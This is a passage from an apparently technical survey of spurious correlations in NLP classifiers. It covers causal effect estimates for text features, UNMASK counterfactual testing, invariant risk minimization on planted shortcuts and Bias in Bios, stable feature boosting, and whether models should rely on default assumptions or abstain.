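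They tried this on comments containing "kill", after discarding most of those without other signs of toxicity. They also used IMDB reviews with a rating, replacing ratings of 7 to 9 with a marker and deleting ratings of 2 to 4. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in percent, on groups that break the usual correlation and on all test examples.

| Training | Non-toxic with "kill" | All comments | Negative with high rating | Positive without high rating | All reviews |
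|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8 | 79.4 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 89.0 |
| Estimated effect | 10.1 | 79.7 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 89.4 |
| Zero effect | 11.6 | 78.9 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 89.3 |
| Deleting the feature | 15.2 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
| Group-DRO | 44.9 | 73.2 | 55.6 | 68.0 | 82.3 |

Training towards the estimated effect improved accuracy on the minority groups without lowering overall accuracy. Deleting the feature or using Group-DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss, helped those groups much more but lowered overall accuracy by up to 10 points.

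The results do not show that the estimated effect is a better target than zero. On the comments, the estimated effect was slightly better overall. On the reviews, a target of zero gave almost the same overall accuracy as the estimated effect and more than twice the accuracy on negative reviews with a high rating.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide in these tests. The marker for a high rating agrees with the label in about 90% of the reviews, so a program that read only this marker would match the overall accuracy of every method in the table. On the comments with the planted word, one version of the method followed "Treated" in every case, and no other method had a higher overall accuracy.

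### Testing what a model relies on

The estimates so far concern the label. For the model, the natural test is to change the feature and see whether the prediction moves. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, from August 2026, automates the search for features to test, the tests themselves and the repair. Its steps are:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. From 5,000 MNLI examples it produced 625 patterns. Fixing faulty code and merging near-duplicates left 172.
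2. **Validate them statistically.** A pattern stays if it goes with some label in one part of the data and again in a part held back. The program then scores the survivors by how strong, common and precise the association is, and keeps ten.
3. **Screen on counterexamples.** The program takes examples that have the pattern but a different label, such as a hypothesis with "never" that is not a contradiction. It checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often there than for examples without the pattern.
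4. **Run counterfactual tests.** GPT-4o edits the pattern out while trying to preserve the label. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without knowing what it should be. The model counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.
5. **Repair the model.** The code divides the training data into groups by pattern and label, which various debiasing methods can then use.

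All ten MNLI patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa. The counterfactual tests then narrowed them to nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The most successful repair raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. For RoBERTa, accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

On toxic comments, six of the program's ten patterns contained identity terms, even though it had no information about which groups the comments mentioned. Ranking single words by their correlation with the label found only insults. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from the patterns raised worst-group accuracy to about the level earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups.

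A pattern that fails the counterfactual test may still influence the model. The combination of "always" and "never" failed for both models, yet removing it lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed. The test had only 27 usable pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

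A pattern that passes such a test may not be spurious. UNMASK defines a spurious correlation as any difference in a label's probability when an attribute is present, and it relies on GPT-4o to propose patterns that are not essential to the task. In the toxicity data, derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. But Wang and Culotta count those two words as genuine signs of toxicity.

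This also weakens Ravuru and Srivastava's argument about sentiment words. They take the lack of significant effects for these words as a sign that the test screens out words that express the label, but it did not screen out "idiot". The difference may come from the edits, since a comment that loses its insult may still be toxic in a subtler way that the model misses.

The paper's example of an edit shows how hard it is to remove a necessary feature without changing the label. The original hypothesis says temples in Nepal don't take the pagoda form, since "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The program counts the negation as removed because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". But the hypothesis must still deny what the premise asserts to keep its contradiction label. The test therefore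 measures reliance on the listed words more than reliance on negation.

Edits can change more than the intended feature. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the label, but the program often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may not be due to any one of them. The rewritten text may also pick up the language model's style. *RATE* (2024), which measures what reward models respond to, addresses this by changing an attribute in one rewrite, restoring it in a second, and comparing the two, so that both texts have been through the language model. Its estimates of the effects of length, sentiment and other attributes differed considerably from those based on a single rewrite.

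### Hidden intent and biased labels

Bansal and Sharma assume that a writer's intent shapes both the feature and the rest of the text, and that annotators then label the finished text. If so, holding the rest of the text fixed separates the feature's effect from the writer's intent. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) explain that randomly assigning annotators to texts rules out confounding from outside the text. They include MNLI among the datasets with this property, although its writers received the label before writing.

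The assumption fits IMDB less well, because the label comes from the reviewer's own score, which editing the text would not change. Under this reading of the label, the true effect of a high rating is zero, but with BERT, the Riesz estimator put it at 53 points and the direct estimator at 72. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for IMDB, which could be why a target of zero worked so well there.

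Estimation is also harder when the feature is something the writer intends, such as politeness. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer means to convey from the one a reader perceives. Using the perceived property to estimate the effect of the intended one requires the two to agree, and sarcasm, for example, can make them differ.

Even when the text contains everything relevant, the labels may reflect the annotators' prejudices. Bansal and Sharma estimated how much individual words raise the chance that annotators call a comment toxic.

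| Word | Estimated effect, in points | Comments with the word labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 22.3 | 66% |
| "racist" | 14.6 | 75% |
| "black" | 12.9 | 69% |
| "hate" | 5.8 | 68% |
| "guys" | 0.1 | 58% |

The estimator handles "guys" well. Half of all comments in the sample are toxic, so the word correlates with toxicity, but the effect disappears once the estimator accounts for context. The large effect for "gay" may mean that annotators were biased against comments with that word, as Bansal and Sharma suggest, or that the estimator missed part of the context. If the annotators were biased, the estimate describes the labels correctly but is a bad target for training. Recognising this requires a prior belief about what the effect should be. Bansal and Sharma's method lets developers set the target to zero for fairness.

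### Texts that do not exist

If "kill" never occurs in comments about happy events, no weighting of the data can show how annotators would label a comment about a happy event that contained it. The estimator has to extrapolate from other comments. The Riesz method avoids unstable divisions, but it still has to extrapolate.

The problem is worse for properties of a whole text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how an email's politeness affects the time until someone replies. A fair comparison would hold everything else in the email fixed, but the full text determines whether the email is polite, so no polite email has the same text as a rude one. They reduce each email to two numbers, the predicted reply time if it were polite and if it were rude, and compare polite and rude emails with similar numbers. This discards wording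 that reveals the tone but has no other bearing on the reply.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same difficulty for texts that a language model writes with more or less of some concept. A simple comparison works if the two sets are otherwise alike, but steering the model towards one concept may also change others.

Lin and colleagues show that a crude summary of the rest of the text may leave out something that influences the label, while adding detail makes the feature so predictable that some kinds of text occur almost only with it or almost only without it. Lin and colleagues also propose a robustness value, which divides the size of the estimate by a measure of the model's error and a measure of how extreme the weights are. When this value is low, missing information could reverse the sign of the estimate.

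### Averages that cancel out

A feature can affect the label even when its average effect is zero. In the sentences "It was good", "It was not good", "It was bad" and "It was not bad", removing "not" always reverses the sentiment, so "not" has a probability of necessity of 1. Its average effect is zero because adding "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive, and these two changes cancel out.

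Bansal and Sharma's training method would mislabel examples here. When the estimated effect is zero, each copy keeps its original label, so adding "not" to "It was good" produces "It was not good" with a positive label. Their test with the planted word could not reveal this problem because that word had the same effect in every comment.

Ordinary words have the same problem to a lesser degree. Wang and Culotta mention "joke", which is favourable in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and unfavourable in "This movie is a joke".

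One remedy is to estimate the effect separately for different kinds of text. The software toolkit *CausalNLP* (2021) can do this for any subset, such as product reviews that contain the word "toddler". For "not", separating the sentences by adjective would reveal both effects. But this requires knowing which contexts to separate, and smaller subsets are more likely to lack examples with or without the feature.

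The rating in a film review needs the same treatment. Bansal and Sharma kept "8/10" because it helps when the wording is ambiguous, but their method uses one average effect for all reviews. When it adds a high rating to a negative review, the copy's label is as likely to become positive for a review that condemns every scene as for one with mixed opinions.

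## Predictive features that are not stable across settings

A rating of "8/10" may be strong evidence that a review is positive on one website and weak evidence on another, where reviewers often quote other people's ratings to disagree with them. An average effect from a single collection of reviews doesn't reveal this difference. Some researchers therefore call a feature harmful if its relation to the label changes between the texts a classifier learns from and the texts it later labels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, for example, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if there is reason to think it will be different in the future.

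### What stability means

An environment is a source of texts and labels, such as a website, a year or a group of writers. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, call a feature stable if the probability of each label given the feature is the same in every environment. In symbols, this is Y ⊥ E | X, where Y is the label, E is the environment and X is the feature.

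A definition based on stability divides features differently from a causal one. "Spielberg" has no effect on a review's sentiment, but the name would be stable if 80% of the reviews that mention him were positive on every website and in every year. "Not" affects the label but can be unstable. In Eisenstein's grammar of remarks about food, 14% of remarks with a negated verb were positive under one pattern of usage and 50% under another. "Wasn't delicious" was negative under both, so a stable combination can contain an unstable word.

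The definition also has the awkward consequence that a word can count as unstable just because the share of positive texts changes. Suppose "amazing" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. On a website where half the reviews are positive, 67% of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. On a website where 80% are positive, the figure is 89%, even though people use the word in the same way on both websites.

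Ordinary test sets can't show whether a feature is stable, because developers usually shuffle their examples before splitting them into training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys information about which source each example came from. To find unstable features, developers have to keep the sources separate.

### How invariant risk minimization works

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, looks for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

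Σ [R_e + λ · (dR_e/dw)²],

where the sum runs over the training environments and R_e is the average loss in environment e. To understand the second term, imagine multiplying all the model's scores by a number w. The derivative dR_e/dw, taken at w = 1, measures how the loss in that environment would change if the model became slightly bolder or more cautious. It is zero if neither change would help. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

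If a model sees only one cue and gives probability q to the label that the cue suggests, its score for that label is s = ln(q/(1 − q)). In each environment, the derivative of the log loss with respect to a multiplier on the score, evaluated at 1, is s(q − p), where p is the share of texts in which the cue agrees with the label. If p is 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in another, standard training on equal numbers of texts from both leads to q = 0.8 and s = 1.39. The model is then underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, and the squared derivative in each is (1.39 × 0.1)² = 0.019.

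| Model | Loss, both environments | Penalty with λ = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the cue (q = 0.8) | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Ignores the cue (q = 0.5) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The model that uses the cue is better than the one that ignores it, but adding the penalty reverses this ranking. If the cue instead agreed with the label in 80% of the texts in both environments, the penalty for using it would be zero and IRM would keep it. IRM therefore removes cues whose agreement with the label varies between the training environments, whether or not they are relevant to the label.

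Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was below 5. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of the test images. A model trained the standard way had 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% on the test images, while a model trained with IRM had 70.8% and 66.9%.

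### Shortcuts planted in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran a similar test on text. They used DistilBERT to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained only a final linear layer on these numbers. Standard training and IRM therefore adjusted the same weights and differed only in what they minimised.

The three tasks were telling helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways.

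To make a cue that depends on the label, the researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For confounding, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, and the word was more strongly correlated with the hidden variable in one environment than in the other. For selection, they controlled which examples to include and inserted no words. In the film data, for instance, 70% or 90% of the examples, depending on the environment, were either long descriptions of romances or short descriptions of thrillers.

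The inverted tests reversed each pattern completely. The inserted word always indicated the wrong class, or all the romances had short descriptions and all the thrillers had long ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Source of the shortcut | Usual data, standard | Usual data, IRM | Inverted, standard | Inverted, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Label | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
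| Book reviews | Confounding | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Book reviews | Selection | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News | Label | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| News | Confounding | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| News | Selection | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Film plots | Label | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Film plots | Confounding | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Film plots | Selection | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

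IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points on the inverted tests and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on the usual data. It gained most where standard training had relied almost entirely on the inserted word. That word matched the label in 80% of the training examples, so a classifier that used only that word would score about 80% on such data and 0% on the inverted test. Standard training came close to these scores on the book reviews and film plots.

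It did so partly because Grunenwald and colleagues had made 20% of the training labels wrong, which weakened the link between the label and the rest of the text. Their search for the best λ also includes tests with correct labels. These are the accuracies on inverted tests when the inserted word depended on the label, averaged over shortcut strengths, with λ = 100 for IRM.

| Task | Correct labels, standard | Correct labels, IRM | 20% wrong, standard | 20% wrong, IRM |
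|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 41.2 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 67.2 |
| News | 80.7 | 73.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Film plots | 51.6 | 68.5 | 14.9 | 73.3 |

With correct labels, IRM's advantage shrinks to 26 points on the book reviews and 17 on the film plots, and IRM does 7 points worse on the news articles. In the same search, standard training also beat every version of IRM in all the confounding tests, although Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently did better. The gains under confounding are therefore the least reliable of the main results.

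IRM started rejecting a shortcut when the training environments differed even slightly. Without any difference, it behaved like standard training. This may explain an earlier result, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, that IRM helped little when researchers used MNLI's genres as environments. MNLI's artifacts are almost the same across genres, so IRM had little variation to use. It did better when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was, but this requires knowing about the bias beforehand.

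Grunenwald and colleagues kept the share of each label constant across environments, because changing it would alter the best prediction even from genuine evidence, as in the example with "amazing". They note that IRM fails if the strength of a confounder's effect on the label varies between environments, since no single prediction rule is then right in all of them.

### Gender as a clue to profession

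Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a correlation already present in the data, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The classifier had to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. It did not receive gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns often reveal it. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender that was more common in their profession, while in the test environment none did.

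Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on this test was 43.4% with standard training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with very different ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%). Presumably a model relies less on gender when the rest of the text is enough to tell the professions apart, as with rappers and nurses. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

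Here too the researchers deliberately made some training labels wrong, this time 25%, because the words about each profession would otherwise have predicted the label so well that gender would have added little. The test is also extreme, since a classifier in use might be applied to a population in which fewer nurses are women than in its training data, but not to one in which every nurse is a man.

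### Actor names and a break-even point

An inverted test measures how much a model relies on a cue, but not whether that reliance is a mistake, which depends on how often the cue will mislead in practice. Another experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues has enough detail to work this out.

It used ActorCorr, a version of the IMDB reviews in which actors' names serve as the shortcut. In 5% of cases, the researchers replaced a name in a review with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler". Freeman's name appeared in positive reviews and Sandler's in negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each model on the original reviews, on reviews where the new name matched the label, and on reviews where it did not.

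| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Name agrees with the label | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Name disagrees with the label | 0.574 | 0.671 |

Let a be the share of reviews with such a name in which the name agrees with the label. The expected accuracy on these reviews is then

standard training: 0.870a + 0.574(1 − a) = 0.574 + 0.296a

IRM: 0.726a + 0.671(1 − a) = 0.671 + 0.055a.

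The two are equal when 0.241a = 0.097, so a is about 0.40. Standard training is more accurate when the name agrees with the label in more than about 40% of these reviews.

| Share of names that agree | Standard training | IRM with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 75% | 79.6% | 71.2% |
| 50% | 72.2% | 69.9% |
| 25% | 64.8% | 68.5% |
| 0% | 57.4% | 67.1% |

At 50%, the name carries no information about the label, so a model that ignored the name and was otherwise just as good should score higher. IRM still scores 2 points lower because the strong penalty also weakened its use of other words, as its lower score on the original reviews shows.

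Most reviews contain neither name, which further weakens the case for IRM. If the names appeared in 5% of reviews and misled every time, standard training would correctly classify about 0.95 × 0.759 + 0.05 × 0.574 = 75.0% of all reviews, compared with 71.4% for IRM. Even if the names always misled, they would have to appear in about 31% of reviews before IRM was more accurate.

A developer who looked only at the reviews with misleading names would see IRM ahead by 10 points and choose it, even though it does worse in nearly every realistic mix. That choice could still be right if errors on those reviews were especially harmful, but the inverted test doesn't measure how harmful they are.

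A weaker penalty gave a better compromise. With λ = 10, accuracy averaged over the three kinds of test was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for standard training and 70.4% for λ = 100. Misleading names also reduced accuracy somewhat less than they did with standard training. With λ = 100, IRM also overcorrected. Putting "Adam Sandler" into positive reviews raised its accuracy on them by 5 points, but putting "Morgan Freeman" into negative reviews lowered its accuracy on those by 15 points. The model had not learned to ignore the names, and averaging over the two kinds of review partly hides this.

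All these results come from a linear layer on top of an unchanged DistilBERT. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that IRM may work differently when developers fine-tune the whole model, because a model with more adjustable weights can more easily satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

### How much an unstable cue should count

An ideal reader would use an unstable cue but trust it more in some settings than in others. Bayes' rule gives the right weight. The reader would multiply the odds that a review is positive, given its wording alone, by the likelihood ratio of the rating, which is the share of positive reviews that contain "8/10" divided by the share of negative reviews that do.

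Suppose that on website A, "8/10" appears in 45% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, a ratio of 9. On website B, the shares are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 1.5. On website C, where people mostly quote high ratings to mock them, the shares are 5% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.25. The table shows the probability that a review with "8/10" is positive.

| Probability from the wording alone | Website A | Website B | Website C |
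|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 2% | 16% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | 69% |

On website A, the rating settles an ambiguous review but doesn't overturn a clearly negative one, as is right for partial evidence. On website C, the same rating is good evidence of a negative review. A classifier trained on website A and used on website C would give an ambiguous review with "8/10" a 90% chance of being positive, when the correct figure is 20%. The rating is unstable across the three websites, but it is useful on each of them to anyone who knows that website's ratio.

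The calculation assumes that the rating and the wording are independent among reviews with the same label. If reviewers who choose stronger words also give more extreme ratings, the two pieces of evidence overlap, and multiplying them counts the overlap twice.

### Relearning an unstable cue without labels

A developer who moves a classifier to a new website usually has many reviews from it but no labels. Eastwood and colleagues showed that stable features can then be enough to work out how the unstable ones behave. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first trains one classifier on stable features only, for instance with IRM. It then adapts to the new setting:

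1. The stable classifier gives every new text a provisional label.
2. A second classifier learns to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features.
3. A formula corrects the second classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. The method combines the two classifiers' predictions with Bayes' rule.

The method depends on the correction in step 3. Suppose the provisional labels are right for 75% of positive reviews and 75% of negative ones. Among reviews with "8/10" on the new website, 30% have a positive provisional label. If u is the true share of positive reviews among them, then 0.75u + 0.25(1 − u) = 0.30, so u = 0.10. The rating is therefore much stronger evidence of a negative review than it appears from the provisional labels. If half of all reviews on the website are positive, and the wording alone gives an "8/10" review a 70% chance of being positive, including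 the rating lowers that chance to about 21%.

The second classifier can become more accurate than the stable one whose provisional labels it was trained on, because errors in those labels average out over many texts. Eastwood and colleagues proved that with enough unlabelled data the method reaches the best possible predictions if several assumptions hold. The stable features must keep the same relation to the label and predict it at least slightly better than chance in the new setting. The stable classifier's probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts it rates as 70% likely to be positive are positive. The stable and unstable features must also be independent among texts with the same label.

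Sarcasm would violate the last assumption. If sarcastic reviewers both write "brilliant" and award a mocking "10/10", the wording misleads in the same reviews as the rating, and the correction fails. Negation violates it too. In the four sentences made from "good", "bad" and "not", neither the adjective nor the negation predicts anything on its own, so a classifier could not use either one to learn about the other.

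The experiments used artificial data and images. In one artificial task, the stable feature alone would give 75% accuracy in the new setting, and using both features correctly would give 90%. Standard training scored 9.9%, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%. Stable Feature Boosting also scored 88.6% in a task where the features were not independent given the label. On images of coloured digits, it scored 88.1%, compared with 70.6% for its stable classifier before adapting.

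The gains were smaller where nobody had designed the unstable feature. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with each style in turn as the new setting, adapting improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On medical images from different hospitals, all the methods performed about equally well. Eastwood and colleagues think the greatest practical obstacle may be the need for a stable, calibrated classifier. For reviews, someone would first have to separate stable from unstable wording, and the ActorCorr results suggest that IRM does this imperfectly.

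### Using every available feature

The strongest evidence against discarding features comes from Nastl and Hardt, who found that models using all the features beat models using only the causal ones in all 16 tasks. Their data were tables in which every column had a known meaning, so they could sort the columns by hand after consulting research on each topic. For predicting diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

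The anti-causal features matter most for text, because the words of a review are effects of the reviewer's opinion. In the five tasks that had them, these features alone predicted the outcome no better than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks, so a feature that predicts poorly alone can still be useful in combination with others.

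Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and four related methods also failed to improve on standard training with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. The few subsets that did so all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

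Part of the advantage exists because so few features were clearly causal. Only 5 of the 7,491 features were causal in the task of predicting deaths in hospital, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. But models with the broader set of arguably causal features did not perform best in the hospital task either, even though that set contained 1,445 features.

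Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the pattern to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between settings. For example, American states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. A feature that doesn't influence the outcome can still help predict it by indicating which rules apply. Reddy and colleagues proved that when hidden confounders shift, a model generally has to learn relations specific to each setting as well as those all settings share.

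A word's significance can also change between products in reviews. "Quiet" is praise for a dishwasher but a complaint about a loudspeaker. The word "dishwasher" does not indicate whether the reviewer is satisfied, but a classifier that ignored it could not determine whether "quiet" was positive or negative.

### The size of the change to prepare for

Defenders of causal and stable features can reply that their claim is about worst-case error, not average accuracy. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) state the standard result in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. If the features can change in any way but the process that produces the label from its causes stays the same, a model that uses only the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. They add that using only direct causes may be too cautious, because real changes may not be arbitrarily large.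 Nastl and Hardt accept the theory, and in their simulations causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

In the ActorCorr table, which training method is safer depends on the range of changes a developer considers. If the names could mislead in every review, the worst-case score is 57.4% for standard training and 67.1% for IRM, so IRM is safer. If the names will agree with the label at least half the time, the worst-case scores are 72.2% and 69.9%, so standard training is safer. Worst-case reasoning favours ignoring the names only if the developer thinks they could mislead in more than about 60% of the reviews that contain them.

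Researchers also dispute whether the usual test collections include changes large enough to matter. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that standard training looks best on many of them because they contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, and so do not test robustness as intended. Machlanski and colleagues make a similar point about Nastl and Hardt's data, and add that a non-causal relation may be stable across the few settings in a study but not everywhere. This is a fair criticism of the collections as tests of robustness. But several of them record differences between real hospitals, states or groups of people. If harmful reversals are rare there, that is some evidence that they are uncommon in practice, though it is little evidence about settings where people deliberately change their behaviour to fool a classifier.

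How labels are produced also affects the risk. Like Jin and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues expect fewer problems in new settings when people label inputs that already exist. A toxicity label from a panel of readers fits this description fairly well. Knowing which website a comment came from would then do little to help someone who has read the whole comment predict its label, and the unstable features are mainly single words and other fragments. A film rating from the reviewer fits less well, since two people can write the same lukewarm paragraph and give different scores.

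Finally, a change of setting can leave average accuracy intact and still lower accuracy on some groups of texts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that models that do better on familiar data also do better on widely used test collections from new settings, but not on some coherent subsets of those collections. Developers who suspect a particular cue can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for texts where the cue agrees with the label and texts where it disagrees, along with an estimate of how common each kind will be.

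## Whether the subtle correlations used by larger models are defects

Developers can report accuracy separately for cues that someone already suspects, such as an actor's name or a rating, but larger models may also use correlations too faint for anyone to list in advance. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can remove every spurious correlation. They also argue that removing them all would be a mistake, because some are knowledge that a competent reader needs.

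### An arms race between datasets and models

Many dataset builders have tried to remove shortcuts with adversarial filtering, which discards examples that an existing model solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. Developers trained larger models, which solved the filtered datasets within a year or two, and the next builders filtered more aggressively. The table shows early and later scores on six filtered datasets, as F1 for DROP and as percentages for the others.

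| Dataset | Task | First models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choose how a scene continues | 59 | 86 |
| HellaSwag | The same, with harder wrong answers | 47 | 93 |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap using a news article | 47 | 94 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 47 | 88 |
| αNLI | Choose the better explanation of what happened | 69 | 92 |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two things a sentence refers to | 79 | 90 |

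In their view, the larger models succeed partly by finding subtler correlations. If dataset builders kept filtering with ever stronger models, only examples with no learnable pattern would remain.

The rising scores fit this account, but a model that understood English better would also score higher. HellaSwag offers more direct evidence. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, hid the scene and gave LLaMA-2 70B only the four possible continuations. It chose the right one 58.5% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. People had written the right continuations and a language model had written the wrong ones, so the two kinds may differ in style in ways that the filtering did not remove.

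### Why readers need defaults

The argument for keeping some correlations is that readers need default assumptions to understand what a text leaves unsaid. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite estimates that a text states only about 12% of the information it conveys. Readers supply the rest by inferring the most probable context, using defaults that hold unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

One of their examples is the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" With no further context, the sensible answer was Joe Biden when they wrote in 2022. The answer is Donald Trump if the question is about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of the television drama *The West Wing*. Similarly, someone who receives a gift is probably pleased, unless it isn't what they wanted.

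To stop "received a gift" from predicting happiness, someone building a dataset would need to include as many stories about disappointing gifts as about welcome ones. A model that learned about gifts only from that dataset would have no basis for predicting happiness when a story didn't mention the recipient's reaction. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that a fully balanced dataset would be undesirable even if someone could build it.

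They concede that defaults can mislead. People often mistake a country's biggest commercial city for its capital, as with Istanbul, probably because the two are often the same. They also accept that balancing might remove the general claim that Biden is president but leave the claim that he was president in 2022. But much of the context is usually unstated, so they still want models to use a default when uncertain, as people do.

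This argument is convincing about gifts and presidents, but it applies less clearly to the correlations that models find in filtered datasets. Schwartz and Stanovsky give examples of useful defaults but don't measure how many of the subtle correlations are useful in this way, and a difference in style between human and machine writing is not. Balancing a set of labelled examples also wouldn't necessarily erase what a model learned in pretraining. Schwartz and Stanovsky rely on this pretrained knowledge themselves when they suggest replacing large labelled training sets with a few examples per task.

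### Does the argument cover "cat"?

In SNLI, hypotheses that mention a cat tend to be contradictions. Schwartz and Stanovsky mention this as a default that comes from an artifact, alongside others that come from culture and history. Their reasons for keeping defaults apply only to the cultural and historical ones.

A default assumption fills a gap in what the reader knows. In NLI, the reader always has the premise, and the label "neutral" covers whatever the premise doesn't settle, so there is no gap for an assumption about cats to fill. Nothing about cats makes sentences about them false, either. Presumably many of the photo captions described dogs, and annotators could quickly write a false sentence by replacing the dog with a cat.

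NLI does depend on other default assumptions. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" only if the reader assumes that the field is outdoors. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) observe in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that SNLI's labels also assume that both sentences are about the same man, or the same dog, wherever that is reasonably possible. These assumptions help a reader interpret the premise, whereas a model can use the correlation with "cat" to predict the label without using the premise at all.

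### Guess, abstain or ask

Schwartz and Stanovsky would often prefer a model to abstain or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be delighted or disappointed, but the classifier labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for identifying influential words all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three. They acknowledge that a single sentence doesn't show how common such errors are.

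Their position is not entirely consistent. They defend defaults as a good strategy in many uncertain cases, but their introduction says that a model without enough context should not fall back on them. Taking the cost of a mistake into account removes most of the conflict. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

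p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Ordinary accuracy sets c at 0, so guessing always pays. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that this encourages models to rely on spurious correlations. If a mistake costs 4 points, a model should guess only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. It could then guess that a gift was welcome, if nine in ten are, but should abstain on the film sentence.

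This rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A classifier that is 99.99% confident about the film sentence would answer unless the penalty for a mistake was at least 9,999 points.

### A test for defaults

These examples suggest that a default is sound if it meets three conditions:

- **Context can override it.** If a question about the president mentions 2019, the answer has to change.
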